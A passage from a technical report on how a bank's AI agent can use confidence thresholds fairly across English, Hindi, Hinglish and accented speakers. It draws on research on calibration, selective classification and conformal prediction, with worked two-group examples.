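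A Hinglish sentence has no single language k. This may matter less than it seems, because LACE still worked almost as well when Zhou and colleagues gave some inputs the wrong language label. They also trained a selector that picks a layer for each input without knowing its language, and it was about as well calibrated as LACE on maths problems in several languages. Neither experiment used mixed sentences, but Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work could handle them by choosing a layer for each input. The bank would need access to the model's internal states to use either method.

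### Signs of truthfulness in Hinglish

*Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (Singh, 2026) tests whether probes trained on ordinary Hindi or English still work on Hinglish, which mixes the two. Probes are simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal state whether its answer is right.

1. Singh collected 2,242 questions in Hindi and 1,190 in English, each with a passage that contains the answer.
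2. To make Hinglish versions, Singh replaced some of the content words in the Hindi items with English words from a bilingual dictionary. The target was 40%. The grammar and small words stayed Hindi.
3. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters answered every question. An answer counted as faithful if its words overlapped enough with a reference answer.
4. Singh recorded each model's internal state just before it began its answer and again at the end, then trained probes on the Hindi or the English states and tested them on the Hinglish ones.

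| Probe trained on | AUROC on Hinglish, before the answer | AUROC on Hinglish, after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 0.94–0.95 | 0.96–0.99 |
| English | 0.88–0.92 | 0.92–0.94 |

On Hinglish text, probes trained on Hindi worked better than those trained on English for every model, and usually about as well as those trained on Hinglish. This is encouraging for a bank that has labelled requests in Hindi but few in Hinglish. A probe that works before the model answers would also let the agent ask a clarifying question before it drafts a transfer.

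Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5 gave far fewer faithful answers in Hindi and Hinglish than in English. Llama-3.1's share of faithful answers fell from 86.4% in English to 24.2% in Hindi and 24.4% in Hinglish. Qwen2.5's fell from 81.5% in English to 3.3% in Hindi and 5.9% in Hinglish. Mixing English words into Hindi made little difference, so most of the drop came from the change from English to Hindi.

With so many errors, a gate can let through mostly wrong answers even when confidence scores separate right from wrong very well. Suppose it lets through 90% of right answers and stops 90% of wrong ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.96 if the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width. The share of wrong answers among those it lets through would be about 2.5% at Qwen2.5's English accuracy and 64% at its Hinglish accuracy.

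Singh's scoring method may explain part of the drop and perhaps part of the high AUROC. A correct answer in English would share no words with a Hindi reference, so it would count as wrong. A probe could then get a high AUROC by recognising which language the model was about to answer in. Some results also depend on very few examples. For example, Mistral gave only 17 faithful answers to the 2,242 Hindi questions.

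Singh's main reservation is that the Hinglish is artificial. Real speakers switch languages at less predictable points and spell the same Hindi word in several ways. PolyRoute's Hinglish is entirely in Latin letters, as many people type it, while Singh's sentences keep most of their original Hindi text. A probe trained on Hindi might do worse on "mere bhai ke account mein" than on the same words in Hindi script.

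### Confidence in words and numbers

A bank that rents a closed model may have to use the confidence the model states in its output. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave three models about 7,500 exam questions in each of five languages and prompted them to include a phrase such as "I think" or "I'm 100% sure". Native or advanced speakers rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings rated the phrases from the other two models, both Llama.

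| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate on the exam | 19% | 24% | 22% | 23% | 24% |
| Error rate when the wording was strong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% | 18% |

Strongly worded answers had an error rate about two fifths lower than the overall rate in English, but only about a quarter lower in Mandarin. For the two Llama models, strong wording made no significant difference to accuracy in any language. The larger one, Llama-3.1-70B, was wrong in 36% of its strongly worded answers in English and 66% of those in German.

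GPT-4o used strong wording in 80% of its Mandarin answers and 42% of its English ones, while most of its Japanese answers had weak wording. These differences partly follow the habits of human speakers. A gate that let an agent act only on strongly worded answers would let it act almost twice as often for Mandarin speakers as for English speakers, even though GPT-4o made more mistakes in Mandarin.

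Translating the phrases doesn't solve the problem, because people also interpret them differently across languages. Rathi and colleagues asked bilingual participants whether they would rely on an answer or look it up. Participants relied on 79% of strongly worded answers in Japanese and 66% in English, and were also more likely to rely on hedged answers in Japanese. If the bank's agent writes "I think you mean your older brother", some customers may not take it as an invitation to check.

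Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared hedging phrases with other sources of confidence. They tested 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each of seven languages, including Hindi. The probability the model assigned to its chosen option was the best calibrated, followed by agreement among ten sampled answers, hedging phrases, and percentages stated by the model. Calibration was significantly better in English than in every other language except French, and it still differed by language after they controlled for accuracy.

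The probabilities lost their advantage when the models had to write an answer without a list of options. In a check on models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, both measures were very poorly calibrated, with an error of 0.54 for the average token probability and 0.49 for hedging phrases. Terranova and colleagues explain that, in free text, token probabilities reflect how fluent the text is as well as whether it is right.

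Stated percentages may no longer rank low for the strongest models. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) asked 19 language models to give a confidence from 0 to 100 when they labelled texts. Claude Opus 5 had a median calibration error of only 0.066 across 15 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol both had an error of 0.233, so being large and recent wasn't enough to make a model well calibrated. The study didn't compare languages, so it doesn't show whether Claude's stated confidence is as accurate in Hindi.

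### A better result for Indian English

Ibrahim and Zaki mainly studied Jev, a commercial decision model released in September 2026. They preregistered a prediction that Jev would be worse calibrated on Indian English than on most similar tasks, but found that it was better calibrated.

Confidence can stay reliable on a variety of English that differs from the American or British standard. On 266 items of Indian English, Jev's calibration error was 0.063, compared with a median of 0.157 on seven other short-text tasks. The next best of the 22 models in the main comparison had an error of 0.181 on Indian English. When Jev's confidence was at least 0.9, it was right 92% of the time.

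The result is weaker evidence about whether Jev understands what speakers of Indian English want, because its task was to name the dialect feature in a sentence, such as an unusual verb form. A model can correctly label the grammar of "I am wanting to send money" without identifying the amount or the recipient. The sentences were also written, so the test doesn't cover recognition of an Indian accent.

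A good result on one task does not guarantee a good result on another. When Jev judged empathy in conversations between people seeking and giving support, its confidence was at least 0.9 on 78% of the items, but only 38% of those answers were right. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend checking confidence on a small labelled set for each new task before relying on any threshold. For the bank, cancelling a payment and changing a payee would be separate tasks.

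### The same request in other words

A customer might type "Send 15,000 to my brother" one day and "Bhai ko 15,000 bhej do" the next. If the agent reads both correctly, it should be about equally confident in each reading. If it misreads one amount as 50,000, it should be less confident in that reading. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties for ten ways of estimating confidence, using 11 language models that answered factual questions in English.

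Xia and colleagues found that confidence stayed steady when they kept each question the same but reworded the instruction around it, for instance from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question". They scored steadiness as 1 minus the typical spread in confidence, so a score of 1 means confidence did not change. On one set of questions, PopQA, the ten methods they tested scored between 0.92 and 0.99. These rewordings were much smaller changes than a switch from English to Hinglish.

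Confidence changed much less than it should when the meaning of the answer changed. Xia and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and compared how much confidence varied between answers with different meanings with how much it varied between answers with the same meaning. A perfect score is again 1. On PopQA, the best method, P(True), scored 0.25, and stated confidence scored 0.07. A method that estimates confidence from the question alone scored zero because it gives every answer to a question the same confidence.

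In a simulation, Xia and colleagues showed that the usual measures can miss this failure. A score based only on how hard each question was, without regard to the answers, had almost no calibration error and an AUROC of 0.83.

Suppose a bank's agent misreads 5 of 100 English requests and 25 of 100 Hinglish ones. It gives every English request a confidence of 0.95 and every Hinglish request 0.75. The agent is perfectly calibrated in both groups, and its AUROC over all 200 requests is 0.70. But within each group the AUROC is 0.5, because all the scores are the same. With a threshold of 0.9, the agent would question every customer who writes in Hinglish and none who write in English. The bank therefore has to measure AUROC within each language or mixture, because a figure for all customers together may reflect only which language they used.

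### From quiz questions to payment instructions

Exam questions often require a model to recall a fact, while a payment instruction usually contains the answer, which could help the bank. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points outside English on reasoning questions, so most of the overconfidence came from other questions, such as those that test knowledge. But a model can still be poorly calibrated when the answer is in the text. Zhou and colleagues also tested reading comprehension in a wide range of languages, and LLaMA3 had an average calibration error of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.69 on those questions.

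Multiple-choice results apply best to the parts of a request that have a short list of possible values. The customer's payees form such a list, so the agent can compute a probability for each brother, as it can for each of the two meanings of "kal". An amount could be almost any number, so it is more like the free-text answers for which Terranova and colleagues found token probabilities to be poorly calibrated.

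Topic labels are further from what the bank needs. In Khan and K S's test, a simple classifier that counts words and short strings of letters labeled 92% of the unmixed messages correctly. Complaints about a missing 15,000 rupees and a missing 50,000 rupees also go to the same department, so a model could misread every amount and still get a perfect score.

Tests of tool use are closer, but translated versions can leave out the inputs that are hardest to interpret. The translation instructions in *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) require all numeric values to stay unchanged, so an amount written as 15000 stays in digits in every language. Real customers also write "15k", "pandrah hazaar" (fifteen thousand) or "dhai lakh" (250,000), and a model might misread these with high confidence. Names cause similar trouble, since a customer may type "Suneel" for a payee saved as "Sunil".

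The best AUROC in Ye and colleagues' tests of tool calls was 0.76. Outside English, it would be about 0.74 if it fell as much as the decision models' AUROC did, or between 0.60 and 0.70 if it fell as much as AUROC did for Zhou and colleagues' eight model families. These are rough guesses, because the tasks differ and none of these figures comes from code-mixed instructions.

The bank can run its own test instead. It could collect real requests in English, Hindi and Hinglish, then make copies that differ only in the amount, the payee or the date. Someone who speaks both languages would write the correct tool call for each. The copies would show whether the agent's confidence depends on the detail that matters or only on the language of the request.

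Such a test needs enough errors to measure, and PolyRoute's six on mixed messages were too few. If the agent misreads 3% of Hinglish requests, it would make about 30 errors in 1,000 requests. An AUROC of 0.80 measured on them would have a margin of error of about 0.10 either way, which is precise enough to distinguish a useful confidence score from a random one, but not to show whether it is good or mediocre.

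## Who bears the wrong actions, the extra questions and the refusals

If the agent's confidence is less reliable for some customers than for others, a gate that depends on it will serve those customers worse. One view is that a bank may use such a gate only if its customers share three kinds of burden fairly. A *wrong action* occurs when the agent misreads a request and the gate lets it act. A *needless question* delays a request that the agent had read correctly. *Refused service* means the customer never gets what she asked for, because the agent declines, sends her to a queue she can't wait in, or asks so often that she gives up.

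Banks notice some of these burdens more than others. A wrong transfer leads to a complaint and a needless question lengthens a call, but when a customer gives up, the only record may be a call that ended early.

*This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) shows some of the effort users make when speech recognition fails. Of the roughly 215 users it surveyed in four parts of the United States, 82.8% repeated themselves, 26.5% imitated the voice assistant's way of speaking, and 21.9% asked someone else to operate the device. A bank customer who asked for that help would also let the helper hear about their finances.

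Refusals can cause worse harm than wasted time. Landymore (2026), in *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor*, reports complaints from UK patients who skipped seeing a doctor because an AI receptionist couldn't understand them. Rabanser and Papernot warn that an institution might also use a model's uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve.

### One threshold, two groups

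This example shows how a single threshold might divide the burdens between two made-up groups of callers, A and B. The agent is better adapted to group A's way of speaking.

| Per 1,000 requests | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Read correctly | 950 | 800 |
| Correct readings that pass the gate | 920 | 560 |
| Misreadings that pass the gate | 15 | 90 |
| Error rate among actions taken | 1.6% | 13.8% |
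| Correct readings held up | 30 (3.2%) | 240 (30%) |

Group B's callers answer eight times as many needless questions as group A's and still get six times as many wrong transfers. If one in ten callers hangs up when asked a needless question, group B also loses 24 valid requests, compared with 3 for group A.

The bank could easily miss this. If a tenth of its callers belong to group B, the error rate among all transfers is 2.5%, but those callers suffer 40% of the wrong transfers and 47% of the needless questions.

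Group B's error rate is high because the agent misreads its requests four times as often as group A's, and because the gate lets through 45% of those misreadings, compared with 30% for group A. If the gate worked as well for group B as for group A, group B's error rate would be 7.2%. So about half of the difference between the groups' error rates comes from the extra misreadings and half from the weaker confidence score.

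### The same request in 51 languages

In *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of a single threshold on current commercial models. They sent 1,000 voice-assistant requests, each in 51 languages, as text to decision models from OpenAI, Microsoft and Perplexity. The models had to choose what the user wanted from 59 options, and the gate's confidence threshold was 0.9.

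In one example, OpenAI's model correctly recognised a question about the time in three languages. Its confidence was 0.98 in English, 0.52 in Swahili and 0.30 in Javanese, so only the English speaker would get an answer without a human stepping in.

| Share of requests that passed the gate | English | Swahili | Javanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 59% | 36% | 27% |
| Microsoft | 75% | 41% | 47% |
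| Perplexity | 78% | 48% | 55% |

Even a good gate would produce part of this gap, because the models made more mistakes outside English. To remove that part, Yao and colleagues looked only at requests that a model got right both in English and in the other language. The English version still passed the gate 8.6 to 11.7 percentage points more often on average.

The burden here was mostly needless delay. In every language, at most 8.2% of the requests that passed the gate were wrong. For OpenAI's model, the usual calibration error did not differ detectably between English and any other language, so a bank that checked only calibration would have found no problem.

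Results in Hindi were better than in most other languages. In a smaller test of 150 requests, OpenAI's model passed 54% in Hindi and 60% in English. None of the tests used Hinglish.

English might have had an advantage because the other versions were translated from it. Yao and colleagues therefore also used requests that native speakers of 16 African languages had written, and human translations of those requests into English. The gap was even larger, at 25.0 to 33.4 points in favour of the English translations.

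### What it takes to match the English error rate

Speakers of other languages could be held to the same standard of safety as English speakers if the agent acted only on its surest readings. The price is the number of requests it would then have to stop. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, calculated this price for 16 African languages. For each language, the measure is the largest share κ of questions that a model can answer, starting with the ones it is most confident about, while its error rate r stays within its error rate in English:

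$$\max\{\kappa : r_{\text{language}}(\kappa) \le r_{\text{English}}\}$$

Seven open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters answered exam questions with four options. To keep their error rate in African languages at the English level, they could answer only 7.6% of the questions in those languages. The English error rate was between 18% and 45%, depending on the model, which a bank would never accept for transfers.

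The models got about twice as many questions right in English as in the African languages, so even a perfect confidence score would have let them answer only 50.8% of the questions in those languages. They answered only 7.6% because the confidence score was poor at ranking correct answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.60 in the African languages compared with 0.82 in English.

Recalibrating the models' confidence with Platt scaling, fitted separately to each language and model, cut the calibration error from 0.43 to about 0.05. But it kept the answers in the same order of confidence, so the share of questions that the models could safely answer did not change.

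Larger models didn't close the gap either. Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, accuracy rose from 55% to 82% in English but only from 30% to 39% in the African languages.

The AUROC gap doesn't prove that confidence works worse in African languages. Confidence also ranked answers badly on the hardest English questions, and the gap almost disappeared when Grimbly selected hard English questions to match the accuracy in African languages. When the comparison used questions of equal difficulty in English, 54% to 91% of the gap remained. But the models got fewer of those questions right in the African languages, so the test can't separate confidence that ranks answers poorly from questions that are harder for a model to read.

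The cause makes little difference to the person asking, because the model leaves her question unanswered either way. It matters more to engineers, who need to know whether to improve the confidence score or the model's grasp of the language. The results may also overstate the problem for a bank, since exam questions test knowledge as well as understanding.

### When a higher threshold makes things worse

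Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* that raising the confidence threshold can widen the gap in errors between groups. They used five datasets in which models tend to learn a shortcut that fails for some people. In chest X-rays, for example, many patients with fluid around the lungs have a tube to drain it. A model can learn to look for the tube and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

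| Task | Effect of abstaining more on the group with the lowest accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hair colour in photos | Accuracy fell |
| Land birds and water birds | Mixed |
| Fluid around the lungs in X-rays | Mixed |
| Toxic online comments | Mixed |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | Accuracy rose, but more slowly than for other groups |

Average accuracy rose in all five tasks. In the last task, abstaining on half the examples raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, while the next worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

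Jones and colleagues explain these results with the *margin*. Its size is the model's confidence, on a scale where zero means a fifty-fifty guess between two answers. It is positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. A threshold τ removes every answer with a margin between −τ and τ. If F(x) is the share of answers with a margin of at most x, the accuracy of the remaining answers is

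$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

If a group's margins form a bell curve with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, 84% of its answers are right. Setting τ to 1, which corresponds to a confidence of about 0.88, raises accuracy among the remaining answers to 96%, because the threshold removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. If the mean is −0.25 instead, only 40% of the answers are right, and the same threshold lowers accuracy to 32%, because it keeps only the confident answers and most of those are wrong in this group.

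Few banks would use an agent that misread most of what callers with a particular accent said, but an agent could still misread one word most of the time. If a caller's "fifteen" sounds like most people's "fifty", the agent may confidently mishear it more often than not. A higher confidence threshold would then stop the few transfers of fifteen thousand that the agent had heard correctly and let the wrong ones through.

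Even when a higher threshold helps every group, it tends to help the worst-off group least. To measure this, Jones and colleagues compared each gate with a neutral one that lets through the same total numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. In the two-group example, group B's error rate is 13.8% with the real gate and would be 11.0% with the neutral one, while group A's is 1.6% and would be 2.5%. If the groups' margins follow bell curves of the same width, with one shifted towards mistakes, a real gate never does better than the neutral one for the worse-off group.

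Jones and colleagues tested a remedy that changes how the model is trained rather than the gate. They trained models to do as well as possible on whichever group had the highest training loss. These models were about equally accurate across groups before any abstention, and raising the threshold then helped the worst-performing group on all five datasets.

### Scores that mean the same in every group

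Lee, Bu and colleagues (2021) proved in *Fair Selective Classification Via Sufficiency* that a higher threshold can't lower any group's accuracy if the score is calibrated within each group. A score of 0.8, for example, then means an 80% chance of being right in every group, so raising the threshold always removes the answers least likely to be right, whoever gave the input.

To train such a model, they add a penalty to its usual training loss L:

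$$\min\; L(\hat y, y) + \lambda\, I(Y; D \mid \Phi(X))$$

Here Φ(X) is the set of features the model extracts from an input, Y is the correct answer, and D is the group. The term I measures how much knowing a person's group would help predict the correct answer once the features are known, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. To estimate I, the method trains a small predictor for each group and checks whether it beats a predictor from a randomly chosen group. If it doesn't, the features relate to the correct answer in the same way in both groups.

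*Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency* measured the gap in precision between two groups, averaged over all levels of abstention. Precision is the share of a model's positive answers that are correct.

| Gap in precision between the groups | Ordinary training | Training for the worst group | Lee and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from census data | 0.220 | 0.116 | 0.021 |
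| Hair colour in photos | 0.094 | 0.018 | 0.013 |
| Toxic comments | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.010 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.064 | 0.080 | 0.031 |

The method also improved overall accuracy on every dataset except the census data, where average accuracy across all levels of abstention fell from 0.931 to 0.887. The researchers had removed most of the high earners of one sex from that dataset to create a bias.

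Calibration within groups protects customers from extra wrong actions but not from extra questions. The agent in the earlier example was perfectly calibrated in both English and Hinglish, yet it questioned every customer who wrote in Hinglish. Jones and colleagues likewise studied only the accuracy of the answers a model gave and left the drawbacks of abstaining to future work.

Both training methods need a group label for each training example, but they don't need a caller's group once the agent is in use. A bank could therefore train on recordings from volunteers who had described their own accent and languages.

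### Separate thresholds

A bank that can't retrain its model might instead give each group its own threshold. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) shows mathematically that when the designer fixes how often the system may abstain in each group, the best solution is a separate threshold for each. *A Burden Shared is a Burden Halved* (2021) aims instead for the same error rate in each group among the cases on which the system acts.

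The bank's choice of target makes a large difference. The table shows the effect of several targets on the two groups, assuming that the scores of right and wrong readings in each group follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, the AUROC is about 0.95 in group A and 0.68 in group B.

| Target | A: correct readings held up | A: wrong actions | B: correct readings held up | B: wrong actions |
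|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 30 | 15 | 240 | 90 |
| Same share of correct readings held up | 30 | 15 | 25 | 177 |
| Same share of all requests stopped | 161 | 4 | 133 | 125 |
| Error rate of at most 5% among B's actions | 30 | 15 | 764 | 2 |

A lower threshold for group B spares its callers most of the needless questions but almost doubles their wrong transfers. Limiting the error rate among their transfers to 5% means stopping 96% of their requests, and matching group A's 1.6% would mean stopping nearly all of them. No threshold can give group B as low an error rate with as few questions as group A, because the score doesn't separate right readings from wrong ones well enough for group B's callers.

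Yao and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They set a separate threshold for each language, aiming for a 5% error rate, and tested the thresholds on new requests. The share of requests that passed was still 17.3 to 18.9 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages.

The separate thresholds were also unreliable, as the error rate on new requests exceeded 5% in about half of the trials. The kind of statistical guarantee used in selective classification would prevent most of these failures, but it requires a lot of data. With 300 labelled requests per language, the procedure found a threshold with that guarantee in 63% of trials for Microsoft's model, 55% for Perplexity's and 11% for OpenAI's.

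Translating every request into English before the gate worked better. At a threshold of 0.9, it cut the average gap on requests that the model got right in both languages to between 0.8 and 1.4 points. With separate thresholds and a 5% error rate, English still led by 6.7 to 13.7 points. Translation adds a new risk for the bank. If the translator turns "dhai lakh" (250,000) into "two hundred thousand", the gate receives only a clear English request for the wrong amount.

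### Equal quotas

Another option is to stop the same share of requests in every group. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* tested such quotas in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. In its experiments, a small language model answered the questions first, then passed the half it was least sure about to a larger, more accurate model.

When all four languages competed for use of the larger model, their shares differed by up to 30.33 percentage points. Equal quotas removed the difference with little effect on overall accuracy, which did not change detectably in seven of nine combinations of task and model family. Of the other two, accuracy fell by 0.69 points in one and rose by 0.38 in the other.

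English speakers lost out on average under the shared ranking. The larger model received 44% of English questions, compared with 53% in Bangla, 51% in Hindi and 52% in Urdu, because the small model was more confident in English and answered more of those questions itself. With a bank's agent, the same tendency would mean fewer clarifying questions for English speakers. Whether a group gains or loses from low confidence depends on what the system does when it is unsure.

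Quotas would also do more harm at the bank than they did in this study. In the two-group example, stopping 21% of requests in each group raises total wrong transfers from 105 to 129. Group A's callers answer over 100 extra questions and have 11 fewer wrong transfers, while group B has 35 more. In the study, the harm was small partly because confidence poorly predicted which questions the larger model could rescue. On questions of knowledge and reasoning, it was barely better than chance, so it hardly mattered which ones went to the larger model.

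Equal quotas did not make the languages equally accurate, either. An agent can ask every group equally often and still misread one group more.

### Equal coverage in conformal prediction

Conformal prediction, which gives the agent a set of plausible readings, has its own version of equal treatment. *Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) describes *equalised coverage*, which requires the sets to contain the right answer equally often in every group. (Coverage here is the share of sets that contain the right answer, not the share of requests on which the agent acts.)

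This can shift the burden onto the group that the agent understands less well, even though it sounds fair. To include the right reading 90% of the time for group B, the agent has to make its sets larger, so fewer of them contain only one reading, which the agent needs to act without asking. When Yao and colleagues tried this with OpenAI's model, every language reached the 90% target on average. But English had a larger share of single-reading sets than the worst-served language, and its lead grew from 30 percentage points to 51, partly because the model rounds its probabilities.

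*Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* (2024) tested what happens when people use such sets to make decisions. It recommends equalising either the average set size or the share of sets with a single answer across groups, because both were more closely related to how well people did. *Beyond Procedure* (2026) also favours equal set sizes. At the bank, if the share of single-reading sets were equal, the agent would question each group equally often, but the sets would miss the right reading more often for group B.

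### Why the tests of fairness conflict

These targets conflict for a mathematical reason, which became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that US courts use to score how likely defendants are to reoffend. Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem* that the news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS labelled Black defendants high-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer replied that the scores were calibrated, so a given score meant the same risk in both groups.

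Both were right. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved that a score can't be calibrated within each group and also treat the groups' errors alike, unless it predicts perfectly or the groups have the same *base rate*. For COMPAS, the base rate is the share of people who reoffend, and for the bank's agent, it is the share of requests that the agent reads correctly.

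The core of the proof takes only a few lines. Let a be the share of a group's requests that the agent reads correctly, m₁ its average confidence in those readings, and m₀ its average confidence in the wrong ones. If confidence is calibrated within the group, its overall average must equal a:

$$a = a\,m_1 + (1-a)\,m_0, \quad\text{so}\quad \frac{m_0}{1-m_1} = \frac{a}{1-a}$$

The right-hand side is 19 for group A, where a is 0.95, and 4 for group B, where it is 0.80. The two groups therefore can't share both m₀ and m₁ unless the score is perfect, with m₁ at 1 and m₀ at 0. If wrong readings have an average confidence of 0.40 in both groups, right readings average 0.98 in group A and 0.90 in group B. A calibrated score thus gives group B's correctly read requests lower average confidence, and a threshold of 0.95 would hold up more of them.

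The conflict remains even if the conditions only have to be met approximately. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting them all only if it is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and two groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. A single threshold labels 26.7% of the negative cases in the first group as positive, but only 9.3% in the second.

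Some demands can be met together. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that a score can be calibrated within each group and also have the same AUROC in each. A bank can reasonably ask a supplier for both, and meeting them would remove much of group B's disadvantage.

But no finite list of such tests can show that a system is fair. Smola and Smola proved that if two groups' data differ at all, a system can pass any finite number of these comparisons and still fail another one. This holds even if the agent reads both groups equally accurately.

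### Choosing which burden to limit

Since the bank can't equalise everything, it has to decide which burden matters most for each action. If a wrong transfer is as bad as 100 questions, wrong transfers are probably the burden that matters most. Requiring only equality would be a poor choice, because the bank could achieve it by serving group A worse. A limit on wrong transfers in every group, and a limit on how many customers the agent turns away, would protect group B without that side effect.

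The two-group example also strengthens the case for confirming every transfer. Assume as before that a question does 1 unit of harm, a wrong transfer does 100, and callers catch 90% of the misreadings they are asked about.

| Total cost per 1,000 requests | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| One confidence threshold | 1,915 | 10,450 |
| Confirming every transfer | 1,500 | 3,000 |

Confirming everything costs less for both groups, but group B gains far more. Its wrong transfers, including those made after a question, fall from 101 to 20. A bank that looked only at group A, or at an average in which group B had little weight, might think the choice hardly mattered. If group B callers catch fewer misreadings, they gain less, but even if they catch only 50%, confirming everything costs 11,000, compared with 14,850 for the gate.

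### Guessing who has an accent

Applying different thresholds to different groups requires knowing which group each customer belongs to. In a text chat, the bank can use the language the customer chose in the app, although a Hinglish message doesn't fit neatly under either Hindi or English. On the phone, software would have to guess the customer's accent.

Such guesses are least reliable for the people assigned to the smaller group. If 100 of 1,000 callers belong to group B and the rest to group A, software that classifies 90% of each group correctly will assign 90 members of each to group B. Half of the people who get group B's threshold therefore belong to group A, and ten members of group B don't get it.

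A system that registers accents may also use them for other purposes. *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026) describes a University of Washington study in which models from Google and OpenAI scored speakers in interviews and tests. The models gave American and British speakers higher scores than Chinese and Nigerian speakers, even when everyone read the same script. If a bank's agent noted a caller's accent, the accent could influence how it judged a disputed payment or a loan enquiry.

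A bank can face legal problems whether it adjusts the confirmation threshold for accent or uses the same one for everyone. Many countries forbid companies to treat customers worse because of their ethnic or national origin, which is closely tied to accent. Asking extra questions because of an accent could count as worse treatment, even if the bank intends them as protection. But a single threshold may also be unlawful in some places if it puts one group at a clear disadvantage without a good reason. The EU's data protection law also restricts the use of data that reveal ethnic origin, which a stored guess about someone's accent might do. It is unclear how courts would apply these rules to a confirmation threshold.

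The bank can avoid guessing by letting customers choose. Anyone could turn on a setting such as "always read amounts back to me" without revealing anything about their origin. But customers whom the agent confidently misunderstands may not know they need it.

### Adapting to one customer

The agent could also learn from each customer's own history, which doesn't require any group. After a customer corrects "fifty" to "fifteen" twice, the agent can ask which she meant whenever it hears either word.

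A customer's record is too short to set a threshold by itself. At two transfers a week, she would need almost three years to make the 299 error-free transfers that a 1% limit requires. The bank can instead combine her record with the average for all customers. If the agent misreads 5% of all requests, the bank could start each customer off as if she had already made 20 requests and the agent had misread one. If the agent then misreads 3 of her first 10 real requests, her estimated error rate becomes 4 in 30, or 13%, and the agent starts to ask her questions more often.

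*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) notes that systems that abstain when confidence is low tend to abstain more often for small subgroups. Its method uses evidence from the larger groups that contain a small one, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent answer.

However, an adaptive agent learns from corrections, so a misreading that nobody notices counts as a success and makes the agent more confident next time. Customers who hang up after one bad call never supply any data, though they most need the agent to change.

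### Better recognition

Better recognition can reduce wrong actions, extra questions and refusals all at once, whereas changing a threshold mostly shifts these burdens. If the agent misread 100 of group B's 1,000 requests instead of 200, wrong transfers would fall from 90 to 45 without making group A worse off, even if the confidence score were no better at ranking readings. The mathematical conflict between the tests of fairness would also ease, because the groups' base rates would be closer.

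*RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) found word error rates 1.5 to 2 times as high for people who speak English as a second language as for native speakers. The paper suggests that the cause is the training data, which contain mostly native speech, rather than the design of the recognisers. If so, training on more recordings of non-native speakers should reduce these errors.

Parekh (2026), in *ACES*, tested making a recogniser called Wav2Vec2 ignore accents by partly removing the information about seven of them from its internal states. Error rates rose, and they differed more between accents. Lin and colleagues explain in their survey of speech fairness that accents are hard to remove because they are part of the sounds that make up the words, whereas a program can delete a word that reveals someone's gender from a text. The recogniser needs information about how a caller pronounces "fifteen" to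 tell it from "fifty".

Training on every group's speech or language can also raise confidence faster than accuracy. Yao and colleagues tested a classifier trained on examples in all 51 languages. It acted on 91% of English requests, and its gap between English and the other languages was only 1.8 points, much smaller than for the commercial models. A bank that judged fairness only by the number of questions would have preferred this classifier. But in Khmer, the worst language, it got 13.9% of the requests it acted on wrong.

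## Whether asking the user again corrects the mistake

Most of the cost comparisons so far assumed that callers correct 90% of the misreadings they are asked about. For each correction, the agent has to find the doubtful part of the request, ask about it clearly, understand the reply and change the action to match, and the caller has to stay on the line until it is done. If each of these five steps succeeds 90% of the time, given that the earlier ones did, the agent corrects only 59% of the misreadings (0.9⁵). Correcting 90% would require each step to succeed about 98% of the time.

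An agent that confirms every transfer doesn't have to judge which values might be wrong, because it reads them all back. But it relies on the caller to notice a wrong value, and a caller who says yes out of habit won't.

### Finding the words worth repeating

If the agent asks a caller to repeat a whole request, it may mishear a word that it got right the first time. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) describes PARDON, a system that picks out a few words to ask about while the person is still speaking. It looks for words that the recogniser got wrong but would get right in better conditions.

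1. Two microphones record the same speech, one across the room and one worn by the speaker.
2. The same recogniser transcribes both recordings. Where the transcripts differ, PARDON treats the distant version as an error that cleaner sound would fix. If both contain the same wrong word, it doesn't count as an error, because repeating it wouldn't help.
3. There are often several ways to line up two transcripts. PARDON weighs them by probability, so each token gets a label between 0 and 1.
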